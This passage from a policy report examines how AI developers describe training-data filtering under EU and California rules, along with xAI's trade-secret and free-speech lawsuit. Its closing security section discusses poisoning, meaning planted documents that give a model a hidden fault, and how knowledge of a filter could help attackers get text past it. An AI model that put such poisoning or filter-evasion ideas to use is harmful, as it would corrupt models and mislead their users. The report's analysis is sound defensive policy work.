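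Several developers, including the Apertus team, scored 100% on the data processing section, but none of the lab's 17 questions there is about a quality classifier. Nine concern copyright opt-outs and carry about 62% of the weight, four concern illegal content and carry about 35%, and the other four cover optional remarks and consistency with other documents. One question gives a developer credit for leaving out "data selection practices", which the template excludes. The lab comes closest to asking about quality filtering elsewhere, when it asks how the developer selected parts of large public datasets.

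A perfect score doesn't mean that a developer described its quality filters. The Apertus 1.5 team described theirs and still received 100%, so the graders apparently didn't enforce the rule against mentioning them. Volunteering information can still lower a score. The lab marked down the original Apertus summary for mentioning the removal of toxic content under general information rather than in the field for illegal content.

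Anthropic's result shows that a developer can score well for transparency while writing little about filtering. The company's summary for Claude Opus 5 has one sentence on filtering, about illegal content. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the summary's data-processing section 90% for transparency and 57% for usefulness. The scores and weights imply that the filtering sentence lost half the marks for completeness but got full marks for being accurate, easy to understand and free of material on data selection. The section lost most of its marks on copyright, because Anthropic hadn't explained how it handles opt-outs in datasets from other sources or keeps up with people's requests.

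A developer that has released a great deal can still score poorly for transparency if it leaves questions unanswered. The Apertus 1.5 team ticked a box saying it had used crawlers but left out the fields about them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the section on crawling 2% for transparency, which pulled the overall score down to 54%. Claude Opus 5 had scored 56% the day before. A reader comparing the two scores in August would have concluded that Anthropic was slightly more transparent than a team that had published its datasets, its classifiers and most of its code. By December the Apertus grades had risen to those in the table.

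These points don't make the grades wrong, because the lab set out to measure whether copyright holders and others could use the summaries to enforce their rights, and a missing crawler name is a serious gap for that purpose. People who want to know about filtering have to read the summaries themselves.

### What five large developers wrote

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the most informative of the large companies' accounts. OpenAI writes that it filtered text, images, audio and video for quality and safety, removed duplicates from public datasets and reduced the personal information in them. It also excluded some websites known for piracy. It used the US Trade Representative's public list of such sites, but only as "a signal" in its decisions, so readers can't tell which of the listed sites it dropped. Its measures against illegal content "may include"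 keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

xAI, now renamed SpacexAI, describes its filters in strikingly similar terms. In SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company writes that some of its datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training", and that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". OpenAI has exactly the same two phrases. xAI also uses the same piracy list as a signal. The two companies almost certainly don't have the same filters, and if one description fits both, it can't help anyone predict how Grok and GPT-6 Astra differ.

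xAI did add something in its second version. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab criticised the company for describing no measures against illegal content, and a new version five days later listed filtering, keyword rules and classifiers. The company had to update the document anyway for its new Grok 4.6 model, so the criticism may not have been the reason.

Google described its filtering in the voluntary *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* before it published the legally required *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The model card lists deduplication, safety filtering and "quality filtering to mitigate risks and improve training data reliability". The summary reuses this passage but is slightly vaguer in one part. According to the card, preparing the data "involves, on a case-by-case basis," filtering out irrelevant or harmful content, including pornography,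 violence and child sexual abuse material. According to the summary, the process "may also involve" this.

Google also describes its languages as "representative of the internet in general", but a developer can't assume that its data still resembles the web after filtering. Lucy and colleagues found that filters can remove far more pages from some regions than from others.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes filtering more briefly, stating that the data for Muse Spark went through "several curation methodologies such as cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings". "Ratings" could refer to a quality classifier, and "summarization" could mean that a model rewrote some of the text. Meta doesn't explain either term, though both practices would matter to a researcher.

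Anthropic earned its 90% with a sentence in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which says the company removes illegal content through measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The sentence doesn't mention quality filters, duplicates, personal information or safety. Anthropic is very unlikely to have trained a leading model on unfiltered web pages, so readers can infer from the omission how it interpreted the form, but nothing about the data. Anthropic and OpenAI both name Common Crawl as a source, but neither explains in that field how it chose which pages to keep.

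None of the five companies gives a cut-off, a removal rate or an example of a removed page. The table lists their statements alongside the results of the filtering studies.

| What researchers found | Closest statement in the five summaries |
|---|---|
| A blocklist of obscene words removed 42% of pages labelled African American English | OpenAI and xAI mention keyword rules, but only against illegal content |
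| Two popular quality classifiers kept very different amounts of informal writing | OpenAI, Google and xAI filter for quality; Meta uses "ratings" |
| Removing documents with technical biology terms made a model worse at biology | OpenAI, Google and xAI use "safety filtering" |
| After correction, models trained without 4chan posts were more toxic than models trained with some | Google may filter out "harmful" content |
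| A model trained without most text about AI made fewer misaligned choices | None |

"Safety filtering" could refer to at least three different filters. If OpenAI removed only child sexual abuse material, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of virology should be unaffected. If it removed papers on dangerous pathogens, the model probably knows less virology than it otherwise would. If it removed abusive posts, the experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest that the model may be worse at recognising abuse. A hospital, a biosecurity researcher and a company that moderates a forum would each need to know what OpenAI removed.

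The most useful fact for someone testing a model is the date when developers last collected data, which they must give in a different part of the form. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026, so a tester can be fairly confident that a benchmark first published in September wasn't in the pretraining data. Older benchmarks may have been, and none of the five companies discloses whether it removed benchmark questions. The companies also interpret the field differently. Google gives January 2025 as its model's "knowledge cut-off" and adds that it may update models later, while xAI writes that it continues to refine its model on newer data.

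### Statements under California's law

OpenAI's California statement covers fewer kinds of filter than the EU summaries, although it ought to cover more, because California asks about any cleaning of the data. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve its models' performance and accuracy, and that it takes steps to reduce personal information. The statement omits quality filters, duplicates and safety filters, all of which OpenAI mentions in Europe.

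A reader could infer from this that OpenAI processes its data to improve its models, as every developer does. The stated purpose is also incomplete, at least for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's own European account says the company filtered that model's data for safety as well as quality.

Inflection AI, a smaller company, took more care over the format of its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), which answers the law's twelve items one by one. Under processing, it lists deduplication, quality filtering, dataset mixing, content filtering and format standardisation. The mention of mixing is helpful because changing the proportions of sources can undo or exaggerate a filter's effects. The five large developers don't mention mixing in their EU summaries. But Inflection gives no proportions, and "content filtering" is too vague to show what was removed.

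Inflection also gives one purpose for all five steps, "to train the model". The law firm Goodwin (2025) had advised developers that the law calls for "the respective purpose for each modification". On that reading, Inflection would have had to explain why it filtered content. An answer such as "to stop the model from producing sexual material" would at least have helped customers predict gaps in the model's knowledge. Since the law doesn't clearly require a purpose for each step, Inflection's answer may well be enough.

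Inflection's statement is dated 22 December 2025, days before the law took effect. According to Goodwin (2026), many other developers appear to have waited to see what the leading companies would do, and the firm expects them to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches. It describes Anthropic's statement as more structured than OpenAI's. Structure makes a statement easier to compare with others, but Inflection answered every item in order without describing any filters.

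Anthropic also publishes a long notice about how it uses personal data in training. Under the heading "Gathering and filtering training material", it explains what it gathers and acknowledges that some of it contains names, contact details and information about people's work, but it doesn't describe a filter. In the next paragraph, it mentions deduplication and explains that this can make a model less likely to reproduce its training text. That is a prediction about behaviour, which is more than OpenAI or Inflection offers in its California statement, but it concerns memorised text, not what the model knows or how it treats people.

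### System cards and the Transparency Index

OpenAI ends its California statement by referring readers to its system cards. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model, mostly on its abilities and safety test results. Large developers write more about their models in these reports than anywhere else, but they devote little of that space to training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic covers the training data and process, its crowd workers and its usage policy on a single page. The company tested the model on subjects including software engineering, science, multilingual tasks and healthcare. A hospital would learn more from the healthcare results than from any sentence about filters, but if the results were poor, the card probably wouldn't help it work out whether filtering was the cause.

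The best-known comparison of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. It scores each company on 100 points of information. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers named training data as one of the subjects companies were most secretive about.

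These totals, like the EU grades, cover many kinds of information unrelated to filters. The first point in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is for disclosing how the company acquires data. Anthropic earned it with a passage from the Claude 4 system card that lists public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data the company generated itself. A company can earn that point without describing which pages it discarded. IBM's customers can reasonably expect more documentation than xAI's, but they can't tell from IBM's score of 95 what an IBM model won't know.

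Large developers have occasionally been more specific when they wanted credit for a filter. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Readers can learn from that statement which subject the model is likely to be weaker in, but they can't learn this about GPT-6 Astra from its EU summary. OpenAI made the gpt-oss statement voluntarily, and in December the AI Accountability Lab still listed gpt-oss among the models without an EU summary.

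Anthropic has published research on an experimental filter for weapons material. Chen and colleagues described how the classifier worked, which alternatives failed, and how far filtering lowered a test model's accuracy on hazardous subjects. In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, however, Anthropic mentions only the removal of illegal content, and most scientific writing about pathogens is legal. Readers of both documents still can't tell whether Anthropic used the experimental filter on Claude Opus 5.

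## The trade-secret and free-speech objections

Large developers seldom explain why they describe their filters so briefly, but xAI has given its reasons in court. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks a federal judge to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company. It argues that the law would force xAI to reveal trade secrets, including its methods of cleaning data, and to publish statements it would rather not make. Both arguments would be stronger against a law that required details about filters.

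The trade-secret objection runs as follows:

1. A developer's filtering recipe is secret.
2. The recipe is commercially valuable because it is secret.
3. Publication would destroy that value, because rivals could copy the recipe.
4. A law that compels publication therefore takes the developer's property or, failing that, discourages developers from investing in better filters.

Courts decide the property claim, which fails if the information isn't legally a trade secret. The investment claim is economic, so a legislature could reasonably reject a disclosure rule because of it, even if every court would uphold the rule.

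### Which details could be trade secrets

California law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because it isn't generally known and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has nearly the same test. EU Directive 2016/943 requires that the information not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to protect it. American and European law both protect a new combination of well-known parts, and both let a rival discover the same thing independently or by studying a product it has lawfully obtained.

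Large developers can easily show reasonable efforts to keep information secret. xAI lists confidentiality agreements, security alerts, and limits that give staff access only to the datasets they need, for only as long as they need them. The harder questions are whether rivals already know the information and whether knowing it would help them.

A filter's purpose will rarely qualify as a trade secret. Developers remove spam and duplicates for much the same reasons, and some announce a purpose to win credit for it, as OpenAI did with its filtering of hazardous biology. xAI wrote in its European summary that it filters for quality and safety, so it can no longer claim those purposes are secret. An unusual purpose might qualify. For example, if a company had found that removing descriptions of AI monitoring made its safety tests more reliable, a rival could learn something from the purpose alone.

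The general name of a method isn't much better protected. Engineers at any large developer already know about blocklists and classifiers, and would gain little from hearing that a competitor uses one after the other. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) argues that secrecy is easier to claim for the "nuts and bolts" of a method than for general facts, because a rival can copy those details directly. Hattingh imagines that xAI has invented a filtering rule that produces some ability more efficiently than published methods do. The company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. But even a single sentence can sometimes reveal such details. Before Rathi and Radford published their work on removing individual tokens, a developer that had privately discovered the technique could have lost most of its lead by naming it.

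The value of a cut-off to a rival depends on what else is public. "We keep pages that score above 0.7" is useless to a rival that doesn't have the classifier. If anyone can download the classifier, the rival could apply the same cut-off that afternoon, while the developer may have paid for several training runs to find it. Expressing the cut-off as a share, such as "we keep the top 10%", gives away more, because a rival can try the same share with its own classifier. A court could therefore treat some cut-offs as trade secrets and others as trivial facts.

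The trained classifier is the strongest candidate for trade-secret protection. If a developer built it from privately chosen examples and never released it, it probably meets all the conditions for a trade secret in both American and European law. A rival that obtained the file could start filtering with it immediately. A list of the training examples would be nearly as useful, since training a small classifier takes little compute. A detailed written description could also be enough to rebuild the classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-3 classifier.

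### What a better filter is worth

In 2024, two public projects measured how much filtering could improve a model. One was *DataComp-LM*, by Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues, who built the DCLM classifier. They held the training procedure fixed and varied the data, so differences in the scores came from the filters. The table shows results for models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens. The score averages 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

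| Examples of good text used to train the classifier | Pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-style answers and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Chatbot-style answers and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Chatbot-style answers and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| Approximation of the mix OpenAI used for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |

The choice of examples made a difference of more than five points, and loosening the cut-off from 10% to 20% lowered the score by more than two. A thorough disclosure would include both details. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. The filter can't be credited with the whole saving, because the two models also differed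 in other ways.

Penedo and colleagues found gains of a similar kind when they compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, the larger collection they had selected it from. In small models trained on 350 billion tokens, the educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

Later work improved on both. In *Nemotron-CC* (December 2024), Su and colleagues at NVIDIA combined several classifiers and had language models rewrite some of the text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of their best data scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM's. In 2025, Wettig and colleagues got further gains by adjusting the mix of topics and formats as well as filtering. Public classifiers did poorly on Reflection AI's own hard test pages, which suggests there was still room for improvement in 2026.

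A small improvement in filtering can be worth a lot to a company that spends heavily on training. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California against xAI, cites a 2024 forecast that the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A filter that produced an equally good model with 5% less computing would save $50 million on a run of that size. Savings measured on small models may shrink at larger scale, however, because a filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's suits a short training run better than a long one. FineWeb-Edu contains about 1.3 trillion tokens, so a developer training on as much text as Reflection AI did would have to repeat it about 18 times.

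So the claim that filters are valuable is sound, at least for classifiers, their training examples and some cut-offs. But public filters have reduced the value of secret ones. A company that uses the public DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifiers can't claim them as trade secrets. A private filter is worth only its advantage over the best public one, which is much smaller than the advantage of filtered text over unfiltered text. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large the private filter's advantage is, because a company with a much better filter has good reason not to disclose it.

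The public work by the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA does not prove that companies would keep investing in their filters if they had to disclose them. The Allen Institute is a non-profit, and NVIDIA benefits when other developers' training goes well because it sells the chips they train on. OpenAI and xAI sell access to models, so they gain less by helping competitors.

A developer that disclosed a filter when it released a model would still have a head start, because a rival would have to filter its data again and pretrain a new model. Pretraining alone takes weeks, according to xAI. A few months' lead would still justify spending on many improvements, though probably not on an expensive research programme whose results a rival could copy from a page of instructions.

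### The property claim in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day, the company posted a short statement that it said gave away no secrets. It continued the lawsuit because California might decide that the statement was inadequate. The judge later agreed that this risk gave xAI standing, the right to bring the case, since the state had not ruled out enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

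The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. xAI claimed that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, which it said show what data the company thinks most improves its models. The stronger version of its argument was that the right to keep others out is the essence of a trade secret, so compelled publication is an outright seizure. The weaker version was that the law regulates the property so harshly that it amounts to a taking. Courts judge the weaker version by the economic damage, the character of the government's action and whether the owner had a reasonable, investment-backed expectation that the property would stay protected.

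xAI did not claim that every answer under AB 2013 would reveal a secret. It argued that the items on cleaning, copyright and personal information would take its property "to the extent" that they required more than a yes or a no. That leaves California free to ask whether a developer filters its data, and puts the dispute over how much more it may ask.

The main precedent for both versions is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1984. Monsanto had given the government health and safety data to sell pesticides, and objected to a law that let officials use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that whether the government had taken them depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law had guaranteed confidentiality, so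 disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the government could disclose its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell, so there was no taking. The Court also held that a company in this position should normally sue for compensation rather than try to block the law. xAI responds that AB 2013 provides no way to get compensation.

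Because of when the law passed, xAI has a stronger case for its older models than for its newer ones. The company started work in early 2023 and had already released Grok-1 and Grok-2 when California's governor signed the law in September 2024. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew what the state would require. Hattingh also finds the state's position weakest on past models, because a developer can no longer choose not to release them. Even for those models, Hattingh doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected permanent secrecy in such a new industry. A filtering rule that applied only to future models would avoid most of this difficulty, since developers would know the terms before they chose to sell in the state.

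*Philip Morris v. Reilly* is a better precedent for xAI. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the added ingredients in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled that the law would take the companies' trade secrets. xAI stresses the court's concern that the lists would make it much easier for rivals to reverse-engineer the products. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, and a high-level summary of datasets reveals far less than a list of ingredients by brand. A complete list of a developer's filters, in order and with their cut-offs, would be much closer to what Massachusetts required.

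Hattingh knew of no company that had won with the stronger argument that disclosing a trade secret is an outright seizure, and thought xAI unlikely to be the first. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) identifies the main difficulty as the very general statements that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI would have to show why an equally general statement would harm it more than it harmed its competitors.

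Federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction without deciding what would count as a trade secret in training data. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) report in *Trade Secrets 2026*. But xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. According to PPC Land, it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also conceded that many companies use overlapping datasets. The order therefore gives little guidance on how a court would treat a company that presented a specific, unusual filter and evidence of what it cost to develop.

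The court issued the order on Wednesday, 4 March 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it at 23:28 GMT that day, and Nathan and colleagues give the same date in their citation of the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) incorrectly places the order on Thursday, which would be 5 March.

### The speech claim

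The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends largely on what kind of speech the law compels. Three tests matter here:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel particular content | A compelling interest, served by the least restrictive means |
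| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial speech that is factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

The third test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the lawyer to add that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell clients about state-funded abortions. The notice was factual, but its subject was highly controversial.

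xAI argued for strict scrutiny. It relied on NIFLA and on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a law requiring social-media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. It also argued that California was trying to influence what models say by exposing data it considered biased. Finally, it argued that AB 2013 would fail even a milder test, because consumers learn more from a model's test results than from descriptions of its data.

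Judge Bernal rejected most of this, finding that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people information about a product they may use. The phrase about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from the law or a legislator. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning, including a passage in which Bernal sees nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. The same reasoning would cover a consumer who wanted to know whether the developer had filtered such data out.

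Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass the *Zauderer* test but thought the stricter *Central Hudson* test fitted better, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Bernal thought it strained credulity to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he left open the possibility that evidence could show that high-level summaries are of little use, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law.

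The statements published so far supply some of that evidence. OpenAI's is too general to help a consumer choose between OpenAI and xAI. A vaguer statement burdens the developer less, but it also makes it harder for the state to show that the law directly advances an interest. A rule requiring developers to disclose the subject of each hazard filter would reveal more, and California could defend it with experiments showing that such filters reduce a model's knowledge. The state would have much weaker evidence for a rule about quality classifiers, whose effects even experts have struggled to predict.

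xAI's last argument was that the law is too vague to follow. It doesn't define "dataset", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The complaint asked whether naming "the Internet" as a source would be enough, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Bernal was unpersuaded, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. A more detailed law would answer this objection but strengthen the one about trade secrets. If California specified that developers must publish every cut-off, they would know exactly what to write and have a better case that it was valuable.

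### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. In its opening brief of 15 May, it argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had acknowledged is not enough. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the company's complaint: the judge had refused an injunction on the speculation that California might find a better justification later. This is probably xAI's strongest point. A state that defends a law under *Central Hudson* has to justify it, and Bernal had found the information before the court insufficient to decide whether California could.

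Bonta replied on 15 July that the disclosures help consumers choose between models and are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, filed a brief a week later with 28 scholars and organisations. They compared the law to an ingredient label and urged the court to use the more lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Ninth Circuit has applied to disclosures unrelated to misleading advertisements. xAI had objected that it has no commercial reason to publish this information, and the group answered that tobacco companies have none to print health warnings either.

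The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, also took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should review laws less strictly when they spread accurate facts about commercial products. Its support is notable because a free-speech organisation might have been expected to worry about compelled speech. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, joined other organisations and researchers in arguing that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), its web page on the case, adds that removing some kinds of data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. That is a good argument for some disclosure rule but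 a poor one for AB 2013, because a developer could comply by writing only that it cleaned its data for safety.

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about *X Corp.* The law in that case required social-media companies to explain their policies on contested categories of speech, and the Ninth Circuit thought this forced them to reveal opinions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that AB 2013 is different because "there is no controversy around why developers clean data". That is true of removing duplicates and broken pages, but not of every filter. Dodge and colleagues found that a blocklist had removed inoffensive pages about gay people, and a developer's definition of toxic text can be as political as a social-media company's definition of hate speech. If a law required developers to explain how they identify "hateful" or "extremist" training data, xAI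 would be much more justified in comparing it to the law in *X Corp.* A law that required only the number of documents a toxicity filter removed would be easier to defend as a requirement to disclose facts.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court could uphold some of the law's requirements and block others, as it did with California's climate disclosure laws nine days before the hearing. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

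### What a ruling would mean for filters

A broad ruling for xAI would endanger almost any law that made developers publish filter details. If the Ninth Circuit decided that these disclosures aren't commercial speech, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and a legislature could seldom show that publishing a filter's cut-off was the least restrictive way to inform consumers. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's reasoning could also threaten disclosure laws in finance, health and environmental protection.

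A ruling for California would settle less than a ruling against it. It would show that the state can probably require a general summary, and it might establish which test applies. It would not show that the state can make developers disclose a classifier, or even a cut-off, because the law under review requires neither. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would have to justify each additional detail separately. Under *Zauderer*, a court would still ask whether the burden was undue, and losing a valuable secret could count as an undue burden.

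The trade-secret question would remain open too. Except for its vagueness claim, xAI is challenging the law only as it applies to xAI, and Bernal found the company's description of its secrets too abstract to judge. Another developer could describe a particular filter to a court under seal and argue that a law requiring more detail would destroy the filter's value. The court might protect the classifier but still require the developer to disclose the filter's purpose. Even if xAI loses the appeal, it could return to the district court with better evidence, because the appeal concerns only a temporary injunction.

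xAI would probably have a weaker case against a law that let developers send sensitive details to a regulator instead of publishing them. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law under which drug companies report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes it unless it is a confidential trade secret. xAI itself contrasts that law with AB 2013, which gives developers no way to mark anything as confidential.

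### How EU law weighs secrets

Directive 2016/943 leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities, so it gives companies no general right to refuse. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, so courts have to weigh a company's interests against other people's rights.

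The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained how to do this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment suggested she couldn't afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached its result. EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the company said its method was a trade secret.

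The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law can't replace this case-by-case review with a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

The European case concerned an automated decision about an individual, so it gives nobody a right to learn how a developer filtered its pretraining data. But its approach avoids a problem in the American litigation, where xAI tried to prove that its information was valuable without describing it. An official could look at the classifier before deciding whether the public needed to know anything about it.

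The Court also ruled that a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal information. A developer could similarly tell the owner of the beekeeping forum that longer threads would have passed the filter, without publishing the classifier or its cut-off.

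## The security objections

A developer willing to explain its filter to the beekeepers might hesitate to explain it to someone trying to get harmful text into its training data. Developers and their trade associations often cite security as well as trade secrets when they ask for limits on disclosure, but they seldom explain what would go wrong.

In January 2025, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, published its own template for describing training data. Its first principle is that transparency "may not compromise AI model safety" or trade secrets (*AI Transparency*, 2025). DigitalEurope (2024), another industry group, had already asked the EU to protect "model safety" in the public summary. In February 2025, Google Germany sent two papers to German federal ministries, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (*Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards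 für KI-Modelle*, 2025). One of them, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warns that the EU's template would jeopardise "model security" but does not explain how.

The other is *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint statement by several AI developers. They mention "information hazards" and object to giving "exhaustive details about harmful content mitigation methods". But they list those details as trade secrets. Their separate list of cybersecurity and privacy risks covers other matters, such as the locations of data centres.

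Security hardly featured in the early debate over California's AB 2013, although the April 2024 draft asked for more than the final law does, including a description of how developers had cleaned each dataset. Industry groups objected to the burden, the unclear terms, the risk of liability and the loss of trade secrets, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024). Five months later, the Software & Information Industry Association, which opposed the draft, told the EU's AI Office that the office had to balance transparency against "exposing models to increased security risk" (SIIA, 2024). O'Brien and colleagues attribute companies' silence about pretraining to competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits.

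A security objection can be sound even if companies raise it selectively. There are three separate claims to assess: that people could tailor harmful text to pass a known filter, that a list of removed material would show people what to look for, and that published methods would help foreign competitors.

### Planting text that passes a known filter

Anyone can put a page on the web, and a developer's crawler may collect it. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), lists maliciously modified data among the risks of collecting and processing training data. Outsiders can tamper with large datasets no matter how a developer obtained them, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

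*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, and that this number stayed about the same as models and datasets grew. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for the largest models.

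If a few documents are enough to plant a fault in a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, so any information about what it misses could matter. But Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data and didn't test whether a filter would have stopped them. They also didn't test whether the faults would survive realistic post-training, and their largest model had only 13 billion parameters. Their study is good evidence that planted text is a threat, but it doesn't show how much publishing filters would increase it.

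The risk comes from disclosing details that let an attacker check in advance whether a page would pass the filter, such as the classifier, the complete rules or the blocklist. Disclosing the cut-off score is also risky if the classifier is already public. A filter's purpose or removal rate is much less useful to an attacker. For example, the Apertus team removed the most toxic 5% of documents. No one can work out from that figure alone whether a particular page survived, but anyone can score the page with the classifiers the team released. Researchers also need to be able to check individual pages to test a filter for bias against a dialect, so it is hard to help them without also helping attackers.

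One reply is that protection shouldn't depend on secrecy. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a filter that stops working once people understand it was never a good defence. The comparison is imperfect because a filter has no key that its owner can easily replace. Every classifier makes mistakes, and someone with a copy can search for them at leisure. Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to find, though it doesn't correct them.

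A better reply is that a developer that describes its filter when it releases a model can't help anyone plant text in the data that the model has already learned from. Similarly, Souly and colleagues justified publishing their results partly on the grounds that an attacker has to choose the planted text before the defender inspects the data and tests the model. The description could still help someone target the developer's next model if the developer keeps the same filter.

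Many filters are already public. A developer that uses the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier gets little protection from hiding which one it uses, since an attacker could study both. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for a private filter that a developer built to detect deliberate manipulation.

### A guide to hazardous material

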